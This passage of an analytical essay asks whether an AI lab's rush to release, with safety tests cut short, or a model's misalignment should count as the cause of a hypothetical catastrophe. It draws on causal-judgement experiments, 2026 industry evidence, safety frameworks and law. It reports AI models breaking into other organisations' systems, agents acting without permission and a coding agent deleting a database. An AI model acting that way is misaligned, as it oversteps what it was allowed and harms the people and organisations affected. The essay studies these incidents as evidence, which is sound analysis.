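| 2 | 183 | As in study 1, but with no rule about who may take pens | No significant effect |
| 3 | 216 | How often each of the two people takes pens | Higher for someone who usually takes them |
| 4 | 167 | As in study 3, but with no rule | Higher for someone who usually takes them |
| 5 | 198 | As in study 3, in a rewritten story | Higher for someone who usually takes them |
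| 6 | 760 | Both group and individual habits, in the rewritten story | Higher for someone who usually takes them; no effect of the group's habits |

In the original story, the receptionist ran out of pens some hours after the professor and the assistant took theirs, so participants might have assumed that a person who usually took pens had taken several more in the meantime. The rewritten story removed the delay, and the result was the same.

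In study 3, habit had a stronger effect than the rule. When the professor broke the rule but rarely took pens, and the assistant had permission and usually took them, people rated the assistant as more of a cause than the professor.

Sytsma and colleagues had predicted these results from the view that people use "cause" to say who is responsible. They argue that other people's behaviour may help explain what someone did but does little to excuse it, and that the person's own habits matter more. Someone who jaywalks every day is more to blame for an eventual accident than someone who does it once, because the habit made an accident more likely.

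If the same applies to AI labs, people would not discount racing as a cause merely because every lab does it. That would undermine the comparison between racing and oxygen, and with it the main statistical argument for treating racing as a mere condition. Rarity might still make the misalignment stand out, since Sytsma and colleagues studied the conduct of people, not machines.

Lab A's own record would matter too. Under Hart and Honoré's criterion, a record of completed tests makes racing a better candidate for the cause, so it would count against Lab A. According to Sytsma and colleagues, however, people would be less inclined to blame the catastrophe on a single lapse than on a habit, so the same record would count in Lab A's favour.

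I would be cautious about applying these results to a catastrophe. All six studies used versions of one story about pens, and the participants judged individuals rather than companies. Also, the lack of an effect of group habits in this story does not show that frequency never matters. Five years later, Phillips and Kominsky still regarded it as well known that people are more inclined to call an event the cause if it was very unlikely. The two findings may be compatible, because a person can do something unusual for a group without surprising those who know her.

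### Causation or responsibility?

Samland and Waldmann (2016), in *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences*, also doubt that the pen experiment measured causal judgement. They argue that when people are asked whether a person caused something, they may take the question to be about what the person contributed or about whether the person is accountable. They compare this explanation with theories like Hitchcock and Knobe's and with the view that people exaggerate the causal influence of those they blame. They conclude that their five experiments support the accountability explanation.

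Phillips and Kominsky describe one of these experiments. Tom has two gardeners, Alex and Benni, and wants them both to use the same fertilizer because he has read that a mixture could damage his plants. Alex uses the right fertilizer, Benni uses another, and the plants they both look after are damaged. In some versions, Benni decides to use the wrong fertilizer. In others, he picks it up by accident, Tom forgets to tell him about the change in fertilizer, or Alex lies to him.

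The violation affected judgements about the gardeners but not about the chemicals, and the gardener's knowledge also made a difference. Samland and Waldmann argue that if breaking the rule made the whole event abnormal, people should have treated Benni's fertilizer as more of a cause too. They think people took the question about the gardeners to be about accountability, which doesn't apply to a chemical.

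The choice of verb may also matter. In *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm*, Schwenkler and Sievers point out that people often describe causation with verbs such as "put", "break" and "take" instead of "cause". Using a modified pen story, they asked whether Professor Smith caused the problem and whether he took a pen. Participants read only that he went to look for one, so they had to infer both answers. The mean rating for causing the problem was 5.32 when he lacked permission to take pens and 3.70 when he had it. For taking a pen, the means were 5.82 and 5.97, which did not differ significantly.

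Schwenkler and Sievers think this supports the responsibility view. But they acknowledge that "took a pen" does not describe an outcome that needed both people's actions. Hitchcock and Knobe's theory might therefore not predict an effect there either.

If the responsibility view is right, a survey in which most people said racing caused the catastrophe might show only that they held Lab A responsible. Summers's warning about circular reasoning would then apply to the survey.

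Hitchcock and Knobe used the drug and machine stories to answer this kind of objection about blame. Nobody can be to blame for the patient's recovery, since it is a good outcome, and nobody can literally blame a wire. Yet people still favoured the factor that broke a norm as the cause. They also don't seem to be simply confusing causation with blame, because trained philosophers gave the same pattern of answers.

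The drug story is good evidence against an explanation based on blame, but responsibility is broader than blame. People can be responsible for good outcomes, and a doctor who knowingly takes a risk may seem more responsible for the result than a pharmacist who checks the stock. The machine story is harder to explain by responsibility. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a thing can be "to blame" in a broader, non-moral sense that may apply to the wire. But if "the wire was to blame" means only that the wire was the faulty part that led to the short circuit, the responsibility view is hard to distinguish from the theory it opposes.

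Phillips and Kominsky offer a different reply to the gardener experiment. When Benni breaks the rule, people may imagine him choosing the right fertilizer without imagining the chemical behaving differently. To test this, they repeated the experiment but first asked participants whether it was relevant to consider what each gardener, action or chemical could have done differently. Judgements of relevance followed much the same pattern as the causal judgements, including the differences between versions. For the factor that broke the norm, the two judgements correlated at 0.55.

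*Cause and Burn*, a paper on people's use of causal language, reports a similar result for the pen story from Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015). Judgements about whether things would have been different without the professor's action helped explain how far people called him the cause.

In a further experiment, Phillips and Kominsky removed the norm violations. The professor had permission to take a pencil, and his lever worked properly. Some participants described a way he might not have taken the pencil, and others described a way the lever might not have produced it. A third group just described the story. On a scale from 0 to 100, the mean rating for the professor as the cause was 33 among those who imagined him acting differently and 18 among those who imagined no alternative. For the lever, the corresponding means were 20 and 9.

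These ratings are all low, so most people evidently did not think either the professor or the lever was the cause. But responsibility does not easily explain the differences, because neither had broken a norm. The differences also suggest that the way an investigator writes a report can influence what its readers see as the cause. A long chapter on what Lab A could have done differently would probably make racing seem more like the cause, and a long chapter on how developers could have given the model a different goal would do the same for misalignment.

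The lever experiments make it unlikely that responsibility explains the whole effect of norms. The two views are harder to separate when it comes to people's conduct. Both predict that breaking a rule will make Lab A's decision seem more like the cause, and both can allow for excuses. Benni's ignorance, for example, might make him less accountable, or it might make it seem less relevant to ask what he should have done. Lab A has only a partial excuse, since it did not know about the model's goal but did know that it was cutting its own tests.

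The wording of the question will probably affect the answers in any survey about the worked case. When Phillips and Kominsky asked who caused the problem, participants considered the professor and the assistant, and when they asked what caused it, participants considered the two levers, so nobody had to choose between the professor and a lever. Similarly, asking who caused the catastrophe would direct attention to Lab A and its rival, while asking what caused it would make respondents more likely to choose the model's goal. A fair survey would need to offer racing and misalignment as answers to the same question.

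## Establishing what is usual: how common racing and misalignment are

The statistical argument for treating racing as a mere condition has so far rested on the assumptions that AI developers usually cut planned tests when a rival draws near and that few models have a dangerous unintended goal. Evidence could show either assumption to be false. But measuring how common something is requires choosing how to describe it and which reference class to use, and different choices give different answers about what was usual in Lab A's case.

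### What to count

Lab A's conduct fits three descriptions, each more detailed than the last. The first is that it competed to release first. The second adds that it left planned safety tests unfinished, and the third specifies that it skipped nine of the twelve planned weeks of testing. Every case that fits a more detailed description also fits the less detailed ones, so adding detail can only lower the number of matching cases or leave it unchanged.

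If racing means competing to release models, nearly every developer is racing. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a Nikkei count of 16 models that ten Chinese companies launched in September 2026, and says that the big American labs launched or updated at least 10 to 12 models and variants in the same month. But these figures don't show how much testing each developer had planned or how much it did. A lab with enough testers could finish every test and still release as often as a lab that skipped them.

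At the other extreme, enough detail makes any event unique. Perhaps no other developer has ever cut exactly nine weeks out of twelve, but that would not make Lab A's decision abnormal in any useful sense. A reasonable description includes only the details that made a difference to the outcome. Competing alone would not have led to the catastrophe, but the missing tests made a difference, so the events to count are releases made before the developer finished its own planned safety tests.

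By this rule, the motive is irrelevant, because the model would have done the same damage if Lab A had cut its tests to save money. The motive still matters for prevention, since an agreement between rivals would remove competition as a reason for cutting tests but not the wish to save money. An investigator may therefore want to count both the releases with unfinished tests and the smaller number in which a rival was the reason.

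How common misalignment seems also depends on how it is described. Every day, AI systems do things that nobody wanted, but the worked case requires an unintended goal that three weeks of testing miss and that then leads to a catastrophe, and there is no known case of that. An advocate for Lab A could describe racing broadly and misalignment narrowly, and conclude that everybody races and that misalignment is a freak event. A critic could do the reverse. A fair comparison describes both in about the same detail, for example by comparing how often labs release models with planned safety tests unfinished and how often models have an unintended goal that could do serious harm.

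### Which cases to count among

With these descriptions fixed, the verdict still depends on the reference class. The first two rows of this table are rough expectations, not measurements:

| Reference class | Releasing with planned safety tests unfinished | A serious unintended goal, or its nearest equivalent | What stands out statistically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firms in general | Common, because firms often release a product and fix it later | Very rare, because most programs don't pursue goals | Misalignment |
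| Makers of medicines and aircraft | Rare | Common before testing, because many candidate drugs turn out to be harmful or useless | Racing |
| Frontier AI developers | Disputed | Disputed | Depends on the evidence |

Each class has some merit. In October 2026 David Robinson, a safety employee who had just resigned from OpenAI, criticised the company for relying on "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, roughly as software firms do. According to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, Robinson thinks that advanced AI needs safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

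Robinson's argument is about what developers ought to do, so anyone who picks aviation as the reference class because of it brings a prescriptive norm into what looks like a simple count. A purely statistical case for aviation would need some factual similarity, for example in how many people a faulty product can harm.

People can also pick a comparison class to suit a conclusion they have already reached. One sign is that they use different classes for the two factors. Lab A's lawyers might compare its tests with those of other AI labs, but compare its model's goal with the behaviour of ordinary software. They would find that racing is normal and misalignment extraordinary, but only because they had chosen the more convenient class for each factor.

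The way a class is defined can also decide the answer in advance. The class "releases made under intense pressure from a rival" covers the cases in which labs have most reason to cut their tests. If we keep narrowing it to labs that felt the pressure as strongly as Lab A did, we may end up with only the labs that gave in to it.

It helps to choose the class before seeing the counts, which Roxborough and Cumby failed to do for their comparison in the pen experiment. It also helps to check whether adding or removing one company reverses the verdict. If it does, the class is too small to support that verdict. A change by one company shifts the frequency by 11 percentage points in a class of nine developers and by 33 in a class of three.

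### How often developers cut their tests

Some insiders complain of haste. Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for twelve launches of OpenAI's most advanced models, wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson was in a good position to judge, but a company can rush and still finish all its planned tests if it planned only a few.

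In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who make a related complaint that labs have many times not deployed their internal safeguards. The complaint is about models that labs use internally, not about releases, and "many times" could mean most of the time or a small fraction of it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to a survey of the industry. Seven experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, and no developer got more than a C+ overall. For risk assessment, which includes testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D− and the other four an F. The reviewers also found that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. If Lab A also had no such review, it was doing what developers usually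 do.

The grades are less useful for showing how common racing is. The reviewers graded each company against an absolute standard, so a low grade means they thought the company should have done more. A company could get a low grade even if it did everything it had planned. The Institute also relied mostly on public information and could not check the companies' claims.

One of its findings comes close to the worked case. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Although internal use is not release, it exposes a company's own staff and systems to a model that outsiders have not finished testing. No other developer disclosed how its outside tests and internal use were related, so a count based on such disclosures would make the most open company look like the only offender.

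Four of the nine developers (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) have not published a safety framework. They may have unpublished test plans, but outsiders can't tell whether they follow them. A developer with no plan can't race under the definition of racing, so racing would become rarer if developers planned fewer tests, even though nobody would be safer. This could well happen, since the Institute found four leading developers retreating from their earlier pledges to pause.

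Published test results don't help much either. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all leading developers report their models' results on capability tests, while responsible AI testing is increasing but not keeping up. But a developer may run a safety test without publishing the result.

### What experts and models predict

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated the severity of "competitive dynamics" at 3.49 out of 5, level with the highest-rated risks. They estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6%) that it would lead to catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million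 deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Their estimate was 7% if organisations and governments made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk.

The 16.6% figure reflects experts' judgments of how much harm competition might do, not how many developers cut their tests. An expert could think that every lab races but expect little harm from it, or that racing is rare but disastrous. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies. They also define competitive dynamics broadly, to cover any rapid development or deployment for advantage that makes unsafe releases more likely.

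The experts' written reasons are more relevant. One expert expected market forces to push firms to release models even when the firms knew serious harm was probable, and said car and chemical companies had behaved the same way. If so, hazardous industries are less careful than the table suggests, and a regulator that compared AI developers with them might find racing less unusual than it expected. Another expert thought developers could reduce racing fairly easily, for instance by forming a jointly owned insurance company to police one another.

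Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers a theoretical reason to expect racing. Tan's model runs in continuous time, but a single comparison gives the main idea. Let V be the prize for deploying first, I the cost of doing so, S what the runner-up gets, and L the expected loss from a catastrophe that would hit both rivals equally:

Going first = V − I − L

Going second = S − L

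The advantage of going first is V − I − S. The expected loss L appears in both lines and cancels out, so it gives neither rival a reason to wait, however large it is. For example, if V is 10, I is 4, S is 0 and L is 9, going first is worth −3 and going second is worth −9, so each rival would rather go first even though it expects a net loss from doing so.

The cancellation requires L to be the same whoever goes first. In the worked case, Lab A's full tests would have stopped the catastrophe. If the rival's model was safe, L would have been 0 had Lab A waited, and with these numbers waiting would have been worth 0 instead of −3. Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. Tan cites the resignations of safety researchers from leading labs in 2024 as evidence that developers give up safety for speed. The model therefore explains why racing might be common, but does not establish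 that it is.

The pressure may also differ between countries. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a contest to build human-level AI first could become a race to the bottom on safety. But they think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The 16 Chinese releases in a month don't contradict this, because a company can release many modest models without trying to build the most powerful one.

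### The pauses of 2026

Developers do not always race when rivals are close behind. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Lab A did the opposite, so not all developers behave as it did.

Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if not satisfied by January. This is some evidence against Tan's prediction that even a smaller disaster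 would not slow the race, because Anthropic slowed down without one, though only for a few weeks.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The research organisation METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay in late 2026 would lose about as much progress as a twelve-week delay a year earlier, which supports Amodei's point. But it also means that Anthropic could accept the whole delay and still advance much further in a year than it used to.

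Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but the rise doesn't suggest that investors thought the delay would ruin the company. To argue that it had no real choice, Lab A would need to show that a delay threatened it with something like ruin.

OpenAI's decision is more relevant than Anthropic's to how often developers cut their tests, because OpenAI held back a model that it had been about to release. Anthropic delayed the start of training, which is weak evidence of whether it finishes its planned tests before a release.

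Publicity makes the true frequency harder to estimate. Pauses and protest resignations make the news, but a developer gets no attention for quietly finishing its tests, and developers that cut tests try to keep it quiet. In September 2026, when OpenAI shelved one model, American labs launched or updated at least ten others. To know how normal Lab A's conduct was, we would need the planned and actual length of testing for each of those models. The insiders, the index and the Delphi study do not provide these figures.

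The evidence makes it very likely that competition and thin safety testing are both usual among AI developers. The argument for treating racing as a mere condition requires that developers usually cut planned tests short, and the evidence doesn't settle whether they do.

### How common misalignment is

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. KTVU lists cases at OpenAI (the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face), Anthropic, Meta and Google. The Future of Life Institute had already recorded an incident at Alibaba Cloud in which an AI agent acted without permission. Five of the nine developers in the institute's index have therefore had at least one case of unauthorised action, which makes such behaviour common when counted by developer.

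Misalignment is extremely rare when counted by test run. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, or one for every 47,000 runs. For the worked case, we need the share of models that have a dangerous unintended goal. These figures don't measure that directly, because a model could have such a goal through thousands of runs and act on it in only one.

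Some of these incidents may not have involved an unintended goal. Meta blamed its case on a misconfiguration that let the model reach the internet during an outside firm's cybersecurity test. For example, testers might tell a model to break into a practice target but forget to close off the network, and the model might then attack a real company, mistaking it for the target. The model would be pursuing the goal its testers gave it, and the mistake would be theirs. If the model had identified the company as real and off limits and attacked it anyway, that would be much better evidence of misalignment.

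The break-ins at Anthropic and Google also came to light in connection with evaluations, so the same doubt applies to them. KTVU also mentions that AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce, the research lab that reported the attempts, did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, so they should not count against any developer.

GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, which suggests a problem with the model and not just with a test's setup. The shelving therefore makes racing look less universal and misalignment look more common. However, unauthorised behaviour does not always come from an unintended goal. A model might exceed its permissions because it pursues the intended goal too eagerly, and whether that counts as misalignment depends on whether the developers intended it to stay within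 them.

There may be other cases that nobody has disclosed. Google's model broke into three companies in May, but Google reported this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired about it. Disclosures could also rise because of better detection or greater pressure to report, even if models misbehave no more often than before.

### How developers and experts rate the risk

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains Anthropic's delay. He writes that training the next generation of models would require a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time". This is a low rating of Anthropic's own work, though not an estimate that current models have dangerous goals. Still, a company that thought misalignment was very rare would have had less reason to wait. OpenAI's spokesperson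 was more reassuring, saying that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. Both companies have an interest in how the public sees them, and neither statement includes an estimate of how common misalignment is.

In the Delphi study, the experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 without further mitigation, and 9% with it. The 17% figure is almost the same as the one for competitive dynamics, so the study gives little support to the idea that racing is an ordinary background danger and misalignment a remote one. The estimates for misalignment and competitive dynamics may also overlap, because an expert could count a catastrophe like the worked case under both.

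The experts disagreed about what misalignment would look like. One expected many small failures in narrow systems that pursue goals such as profit or user engagement. Another thought it quite likely that a serious case would occur and go undetected during a critical period. A third counted it as misalignment when a coding agent deletes a company's database while trying to complete its task. If such cases count, misalignment is already common, but they are very different from the goal of Lab A's model.

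One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers doubted that misalignment had caused the largest AI harms so far. The reviewer suggested that in cases such as suicides and cyberattacks, alignment was arguably working too well, because the models flattered their users or complied with malicious requests. If the reviewer is right, anyone judging from a list of AI harms would greatly overestimate how often models pursue goals of their own.

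### Rare in one release but expected in a year

A dangerous goal can be rare in any one model and still be something the industry should expect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of releases involve a model with such a goal. In September 2026 developers in China and the United States made at least 26 releases between them. At that pace there would be 312 in a year, and if each carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one dangerous goal would be

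1 − 0.99³¹² ≈ 96%

This overstates the risk, because many releases are variants of the same model and would share its faults. With 60 separate models a year, the chance would be about 45%. Even so, a regulator who oversees the whole industry could reasonably regard misalignment as the World Food authority regarded droughts, while the goal surprised Lab A, which was looking only at its own release.

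If misalignment is to be expected, it is no longer the statistical exception. The same reasoning applies to racing. If 1% of releases came after a developer had cut its planned tests, at least one such release a year would be just as likely. Counting misalignment by the year and racing by the release would also rig the comparison. Both factors may well be normal when counted by the year, in which case the statistical norm gives no reason to single out either. If both are counted by the release, the rarer one stands out, but the evidence from 2026 does not establish which one is rarer.

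## Establishing what is required: the safety norms that racing may break

Whether Lab A broke a rule is a separate question from how common racing is. A lab that races departs from its own plan, but a plan alone does not create an obligation. A man who plans to paint his fence on Saturday but goes fishing has broken no norm. The twelve weeks were required only if Lab A had promised them, its own rules forbade a release without them, a law required them, or it was morally wrong to release the model so soon. Lab A could break one of these norms without breaking the others.

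### Developers' own rules

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will test their models and what safeguards they will apply. Each framework binds only the company that wrote it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, describes three stages (research, use by the company's own employees and release to outsiders) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

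Suppose Lab A had a rule like this. If its reviewers were satisfied with three weeks of results, the release followed the rule. If they asked for the other nine weeks and management released the model anyway, management seems to have broken the rule, but this is arguable because a lab's safety framework can allow managers to reject such advice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety document, its leaders can approve or reject internal safety recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

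A company can also plan shorter tests from the start without necessarily breaking its own rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no minimum testing time. It separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of other companies from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own. One recommendation, close to the worked case, is that once AI can do the work of large teams of top researchers, a developer should be able to argue strongly that it has not trained dangerous goals into its models, even by accident, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Lab A would have struggled to make such an argument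 after a quarter of its tests. But since this is only a recommendation, a lab with the same policy could release the model without breaking a commitment.

Some of Anthropic's firmer commitments are about disclosure. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and promises either to keep to the safety measures described there or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. If Lab A had made the same promise and listed its twelve weeks of testing among those measures, it could have raced by cutting the tests and releasing the model, and still kept its promise by reporting the cut some months later.

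On its web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the policy's first year it finished a set of evaluations three days past the three-month interval it had set itself. It counted this as a failure to meet the full letter of the policy. It also lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one risked rushed work. The admission suggests that Anthropic regarded this voluntary rule as a real obligation, but the change shows how easily a company can adjust its rules to fit its practice. Rewriting its framework after the catastrophe would not change whether Lab A had broken the old one.

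### Exceptions for careless rivals

Some frameworks allow a developer to do less if a competitor does less. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this provision. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a "more protective" level.

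Lab A could not have relied on such an exception. Its rival had not released anything, and we have no reason to think that the rival's safeguards were worse. Lab A would also have had to announce the change. So if the framework required the tests, cutting them would still have been a breach, even with this exception. The exception may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

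Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it completely rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

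People disagree about how much this changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the rewrite by someone who had pushed for it, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The author accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause even if other developers did not. A commenter replied by quoting an earlier description of such commitments, which said that a developer would delay a model "if needed" to get its safeguards ready. The commenter thought it would be strange to read this as having an unstated exception for cases where other groups did not delay.

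Both of them could be right, because a power to change a promise is different from an exception within it. If Lab A's promise had an exception for careless rivals, Lab A could cut the tests in response to such a rival without breaking the promise. If Lab A only had the power to revise the promise, cutting the tests before revising it would be a breach.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, gives another of Anthropic's reasons for the change. Under the old policy, a model that reached a certain capability level would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. A strict rule that led developers to understate what their models could do might protect the public less than a looser rule that they followed honestly.

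The new policy's appendix on competitors makes two promises to delay, both limited to models Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning that they could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their standard of safety, delaying for as long as that takes.

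Suppose Lab A had made these promises and its model was highly capable. The first promise did not apply, because a comparable rival model was about to appear and Lab A had no clear lead. Under the second, if all its rivals had made a strong case for the safety of their models, Lab A had to wait until its own precautions were as good, and cutting nine weeks of tests was probably a breach. If even one rival was careless, Lab A had not promised to wait. So whether Lab A broke the rule by racing would depend on facts about other companies that it might not know. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but this does not oblige it to pause.

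### Public commitments and the law

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, including before deploying them, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These were voluntary promises to governments and the public, with no penalty for breaking them.

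If Lab A was a signatory, its three weeks of tests may have met the promise to assess the model before release, because the commitments set no minimum length for testing. Lab A also did not knowingly break the promise about thresholds, since it had not found the unintended goal. A critic would have to argue that a quarter of the planned testing was not a serious assessment, and Lab A's own twelve-week plan would be good evidence for that.

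The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute found four developers without a published framework, including two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu AI). At least two companies had therefore still not kept one of the clearest promises more than a year after it was due. DeepSeek had not signed, so it had broken no promise.

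The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and it applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 55 requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the risks. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice, which commits them to release a model only after judging its systemic risks acceptable.

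Article 55 does not specify how long testing must last, so Lab A broke it only if three weeks of testing fell short of the state of the art. That standard depends on the best available methods, not on what developers usually do, so if every developer cut its tests, they could all fall short. But Lab A might answer that it had used the best methods for three weeks, and a regulator would then have to show that those methods needed longer to work.

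California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The Act leaves much of the framework's content to the company but makes the company's promises enforceable, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Cutting the tests was illegal if Lab A's framework promised to test every new model for twelve weeks, but may have been legal if it promised only "appropriate" testing. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

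This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise less, or to put their more ambitious promises in another document. OpenAI now has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, and a *Preparedness Framework*, which describes its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise deals with the definitions in California's Act in separate compliance documents. If Lab A had made its twelve-week commitment only in the voluntary document, it could argue that it had broken a public promise but not the law, although the Act also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

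New York's RAISE Act would not cover a release before 1 January 2027, when it takes effect. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under a rule like that, a court would have asked whether the release itself was too dangerous, regardless of what Lab A had promised. The governor's later amendments brought the Act closer to California's approach.

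Stapleton's method of comparing what happened with what the law required is easy to use if Lab A promised twelve weeks of testing in its framework. It is harder to use under the European rule, because we would have to decide how much testing the state of the art required and whether that much would have found the goal. If six weeks would have satisfied the law and the goal would have shown up only in week ten, Lab A's breach of the law made no difference to the catastrophe, even though its racing did.

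### The national aim of winning

Lab A might reply that its government wanted it to hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls it imperative that America and its allies "win this race". Rendall and colleagues cite President Trump's claim that whoever wins in AI wins, and his administration's determination to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers".

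A government can permit racing by repealing the rules against it or declining to make any, which leaves fewer laws that a company could break by racing. But a national goal of leading in AI doesn't release a company from its promises or from laws that remain in force. It also gives Lab A no excuse if the rival was another American company, since the United States would have been ahead whichever of them released first.

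The excuse may be weak even against a Chinese rival. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Amodei put the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, longer than the gap among leading American labs. If Lab A was among the American leaders, nine more weeks of tests would have used up only part of its lead over China, though it could easily have lost its place among American labs.

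### The moral case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write mainly about countries competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They argue that racing is against a country's own interests, and that the same arguments undermine the claim that racing is morally right.

They start from the view that such a race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They then reduce two of the payoffs. Racing by both sides is worth less because it makes disasters such as nuclear war and loss of control over AI more likely. Racing alone is worth less because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, for example if its rival steals the model. The table gives the payoffs to one country, with the original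 figures in brackets:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hold back | 3 (3) | 0 (0) |
| Race | 3 (4) | 1 (2) |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs it is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on a further claim, which is that a country can make its rival less likely to race by holding back itself. Let p be the chance that the rival races if we hold back, and q the chance that it races if we race:

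Holding back = 3(1 − p) = 3 − 3p

Racing = 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q

Holding back is better only if p, the probability that the rival races when we hold back, is less than two-thirds of q, the probability that it races when we race. If q is 90%, for example, p must be below 60%. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers, so the two-thirds is illustrative. But with any payoffs in this order, restraint is worthwhile only if it makes the rival less likely to race.

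For Lab A's single decision, p and q were probably almost equal, because the rival was about to release anyway. The argument is stronger against a general policy of cutting tests whenever a rival comes close, because other labs can see that policy and respond to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race whatever happens, a case they consider unrealistic.

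Another of their arguments applies more directly to the worked case. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range that developers know how to handle. Tests can reveal that an AI system has gone beyond that range, but they lose much of their value when competition makes it impossible for the developer to stop. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

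Rendall and colleagues add that even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe. If each decides alone, the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone, a problem that economists and philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Lab A's confidence in its own model was therefore a poor reason to release it if more cautious labs with the same evidence would have waited.

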